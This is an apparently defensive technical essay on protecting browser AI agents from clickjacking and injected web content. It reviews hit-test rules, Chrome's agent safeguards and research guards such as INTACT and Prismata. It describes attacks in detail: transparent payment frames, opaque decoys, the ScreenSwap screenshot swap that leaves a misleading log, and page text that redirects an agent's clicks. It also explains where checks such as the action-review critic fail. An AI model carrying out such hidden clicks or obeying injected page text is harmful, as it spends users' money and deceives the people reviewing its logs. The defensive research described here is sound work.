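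When a button is covered, some agent tools activate it through the page's code, so the hidden frame on top receives no click. But the same method would also press a button that a website had deliberately covered with a warning.

### A rule for the blog button

Suppose an agent wants to click "Enter the blog" on blog.example, and the hit test returns a "Pay $40" button in a frame from pay.example. A simple rule would block this click:

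*Cancel the click if the frame that would receive it has a different origin from the page in the address bar.*

But many shops embed a payment company's card form in this kind of frame. If an agent buying shoes on shop.example chose the visible "Pay $40" button, the rule would cancel that click too.

The two cases differ in whether the agent could see the frame. A better rule cancels the click only if it would land in a cross-origin frame that isn't visible at the click's coordinates.

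| Page | Element that would receive the click | Rule based on origin alone | Rule based on origin and visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| blog.example with a transparent payment frame over "Enter the blog" | "Pay $40" on pay.example | Blocks | Blocks |
| shop.example with a visible card form | "Pay $40" on pay.example | Blocks | Allows |
| blog.example with an ordinary "Enter the blog" button | "Enter the blog" on blog.example | Allows | Allows |

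The harness can't judge visibility from the frame's own opacity setting. In the classic attack, the frame has an opacity of 1 but sits in a container with an opacity of 0. The harness has to multiply the opacity of the frame by that of every element containing it:

effective opacity = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

Here the opacity is 1 × 0 = 0. Two nested containers, each with an opacity of 0.1, would reduce the opacity of an otherwise opaque frame to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01.

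An opaque decoy on top of the payment frame leaves the frame's effective opacity at 1, so the harness needs another way to detect the decoy. `DOM.getNodeForLocation` has an option to include elements that the page has exempted from clicks, and the harness can run the hit test with and without it. If the test returns the decoy with the option and the payment frame without it, the agent sees the decoy but would click the frame. Filters can also disguise a frame, so it is safer for the harness to apply the strict standard of Intersection Observer v2 and reject any frame with a filter or any transparency.

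Extending the rule to every invisible element would cause many false alarms. Websites often place a transparent link over a whole news story, or an invisible file selector over a more attractive upload button. Limiting the rule to cross-origin frames avoids most of these false alarms, but it doesn't cover an attacker who copies a payment form into their own page.

Comparing labels can partly fill that gap. The model would state its target, such as "Enter the blog", along with the coordinates, and the harness would compare that text with the label of the element under the point. This would catch a copied "Pay $40" button only if the attacker had kept the label.

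### What Chrome's agent does

Chrome's built-in agent already uses hit tests for coordinate clicks. Before the agent acts, Chromium's code finds the page element at the chosen coordinate and returns an error if the point lies outside the window. The code also compares the frame under the point with the frame identified there in the agent's last observation.

This comparison should catch a frame that appears after the screenshot, but it may miss a hidden frame that was already there, because the browser could find the same frame both times.

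Chrome also hides frames from its agent if their origins are unrelated to the task, as Google explained in a December 2025 post. Hiding them can't prevent classic clickjacking by itself, since a transparent frame already doesn't appear in the screenshot.

Limiting which frames the agent can click in is more useful here. According to TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features*, Chrome allows its agent to click and type only in authorized frames. If the user has asked for a summary of a blog post, pay.example should not be authorized, and a click that lands in its frame should fail. If the user is shopping and pay.example is authorized, a click in a pay.example frame that an attacker has hidden could go through, so the harness would still need to check whether the frame was visible.

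Chrome has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each planned action. It receives only a description of the action, so text on the page can't influence its review. But a description such as "click 'Enter the blog'" contains no sign of clickjacking. To detect it, the critic would also need information about where the click would land.

### Judging a click by its picture and its reason

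A harness without access to the browser's internals can still examine the screen and the model's explanation. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, built a guard that does this. They define a visual confused deputy event as one in which the model intends to click one element, but its coordinates belong to another on the real display:

e_perceived ≠ e_actual

They give three causes: the model misjudges a position, compromised software alters the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click. A transparent frame fits the definition but none of these causes, because the model picks the right position in an accurate, up-to-date screenshot.

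Liu and colleagues demonstrated the altered screenshot with an attack called ScreenSwap. Eight lines of code swap the pictures of two buttons on a security team's dashboard, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". A model that tried to acknowledge an alert would click the admin button. The demonstration used a script instead of a model. The script clicked where a deceived model would have clicked, and the admin dialog opened.

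The attacker in this scenario already controls the software that carries out the agent's clicks and could press the admin button without deceiving the model. ScreenSwap's main advantage to the attacker is a misleading log, which would contain an innocent decision and a screenshot that appears to support it.

The guard uses two classifiers, one for the image at the click point and one for the model's stated reason:

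- The image classifier takes a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click point and compares it with examples of permitted and restricted buttons.
- The text classifier compares the model's reason for the click with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions.

In the basic design, the guard blocks the click if either classifier finds a closer match among the dangerous examples. The two checks together take about 14 milliseconds on a data-center graphics processor.

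The researchers tested the guard on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, each with one correct click and three simulated misses. The best combination of the two classifiers caught 87.4% of the misses and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. At that rate, the guard would block about six of every 50 correct clicks. Image and text together caught 34 more misses than the image alone, without blocking any more correct clicks.

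Another test used 20 cases with plain gray buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". The image classifier caught none of the ten dangerous clicks, and the text classifier caught all ten. But the researchers wrote the reasons for the clicks themselves and made the dangerous ones obvious, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server". If a model were tricked into clicking a payment button, its stated reason would be innocent.

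A third test reproduced 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use. The guard blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. According to the paper, only one of the seven was a real mismatch, where the agent clicked "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". In the other six, the guard blocked the click because the button looked dangerous.

These results support using the guard against badly aimed clicks on recognizably dangerous buttons, but they don't suggest that it would stop clickjacking. A crop of the screen contains the same final colors as the full screenshot, so if the payment frame is fully transparent, the crop shows only "Enter the blog". The model's reason for clicking would be something like "Open the blog to find the latest post", so both classifiers could reasonably allow the click.

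The crop also has to come directly from the display. If the guard used a screenshot altered by ScreenSwap, the crop would show "Acknowledge Alert" at the admin button's position, just as the model's screenshot does.

Liu and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for such a guard, and cite systems that found the right target in less than half of a difficult set of screenshots. Most of those models are now old, and Yang and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that newer ones aim much better, at least on easier screens.

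### Tying each action to an element

Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time and doesn't use coordinate clicks. For each element, the model decides whether to click it, type in it or choose an option from it. The harness attaches the decision to that element, so text in an advert can't send a click to the site's "Delete account" button. The harness also rejects actions that the element doesn't support, such as clicking plain text. Before acting on any element that a third party has created or changed, it prompts the user for consent.

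In Iqbal's test on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. He told the model to obey any instruction it found, to simulate a fully persuaded agent.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded with INTACT added a text box and a "Continue" button to the page. They succeeded in 132 of 546 tests. The additions looked like the next step of a form, so the user would have to recognize the problem when INTACT asked for consent. The other eight successes came from 545 tests in which the attacker's text told the agent to click something else on the page. INTACT never planned that click. In those eight cases, it planned a click on the text itself, which the harness would reject because text isn't clickable.

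INTACT would have asked for the user's consent on only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. Of these, 58 involved cookie or privacy dialogs, 22 involved a second domain that belonged to the site itself, and 32 involved embedded services such as calendars. Iqbal used only landing pages, which seldom contain payment forms, so agents that do a lot of shopping would probably interrupt their users more often. In one of his constructed examples, INTACT holds all four steps of a card payment until the user consents, because the card form is in another company's frame.

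Iqbal reports that considering elements separately disrupts 3.7% of tasks, but this figure is uncertain and could be too low. It counts the 40 tasks for which a model rated the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's plan unsuitable. The same model had made the plans, its ratings were inconclusive for roughly a third of them, and nobody carried out any of the steps. The model also rated 10% of INTACT's plans clearly unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones.

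INTACT is also slow. The median plan took 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner, so prices and other details have more time to change. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

INTACT's evaluation doesn't include covered elements, and its security model excludes hostile outer pages, where clickjacking usually starts. If the "Enter the blog" button belongs to the blog, INTACT wouldn't require consent to click it. If the harness then sends a mouse event to the button's position, a transparent frame covering the button would receive the click. The harness could prevent this by first running a hit test to find which element would receive the click, then applying the consent rule to that element.

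### Restricting what the agent can click

*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that gives each page element a permission for the current task. A model assigns each permission based on the user's request and the element's place in the page. For example, an agent reading reviews might be able to see a review but not click anything in it. When the agent chooses an element, Prismata checks that element's permission before Playwright carries out the action.

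In tests with three kinds of pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, a relatively small drop, although the agent was not very capable to begin with.

Prismata works from text and has no coordinate actions, so it always has an element to look up. A harness for coordinate clicks could apply the same permissions, but it would first need a hit test to find the element at the click point.

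A model can sometimes click content that has been hidden from it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces reviews, messages and other outside content with labeled boxes. The model can't read the text behind a box, but it can still click a link or button that the box covers.

An attacker can exploit this when the agent has to choose between hidden items. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks a separate, isolated model whether each hidden project name is "dotfiles", and clicks the first one for which the model answers yes. If an attacker's project tricks the isolated model into answering yes, the agent adds the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues found this attack by assuming that the attacker fully controlled the isolated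 model's answers, so their work doesn't show how easy it would be to trick the model.

Both defenses depend on the site itself being honest, so they protect an agent on a shopping site with malicious reviews but not on a page built for clickjacking.

### Asking the user about the real destination

Chrome asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as purchases, according to *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features with Human Oversight Guardrails*. This works only if the software recognizes the purchase, which Operator failed to do.

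The harness should therefore do the hit test before deciding whether to ask, and write the question from what it finds:

| Source of the question | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| The model's description | Click "Enter the blog" on blog.example? |
| The hit test | Click "Pay $40" on pay.example, inside a hidden frame on blog.example? |

The user has little reason to refuse the first request but an obvious reason to refuse the second. The origin should be prominent because the browser supplies it and the page can't fake it. The label is less reliable because whoever built the receiving page wrote it.

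A hit test doesn't always show where the data will go. If an attacker copies a payment form into blog.example, the button belongs to the blog, but pressing it sends a request to pay.example. CDP lets a harness pause outgoing requests, so the harness could hold a form submission to another site and show the user the destination address. Pausing every request would be impractical because ordinary pages constantly send requests to other sites.

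The question also has to appear somewhere that neither the page nor the agent can reach. A page could cover or imitate a dialog drawn inside it, and an agent that controls the whole desktop could click "Approve" itself. A notification on the user's phone would avoid both problems if the agent doesn't also control the phone.

The page can change while the user is deciding, so approval should apply to one specific action. The harness should record the element, its frame's origin, and the recipient and amount of any payment. When the user approves, it should check all of these again and repeat the hit test immediately before clicking. If the amount has risen from $40 to $400, for example, the harness should ask the user again.
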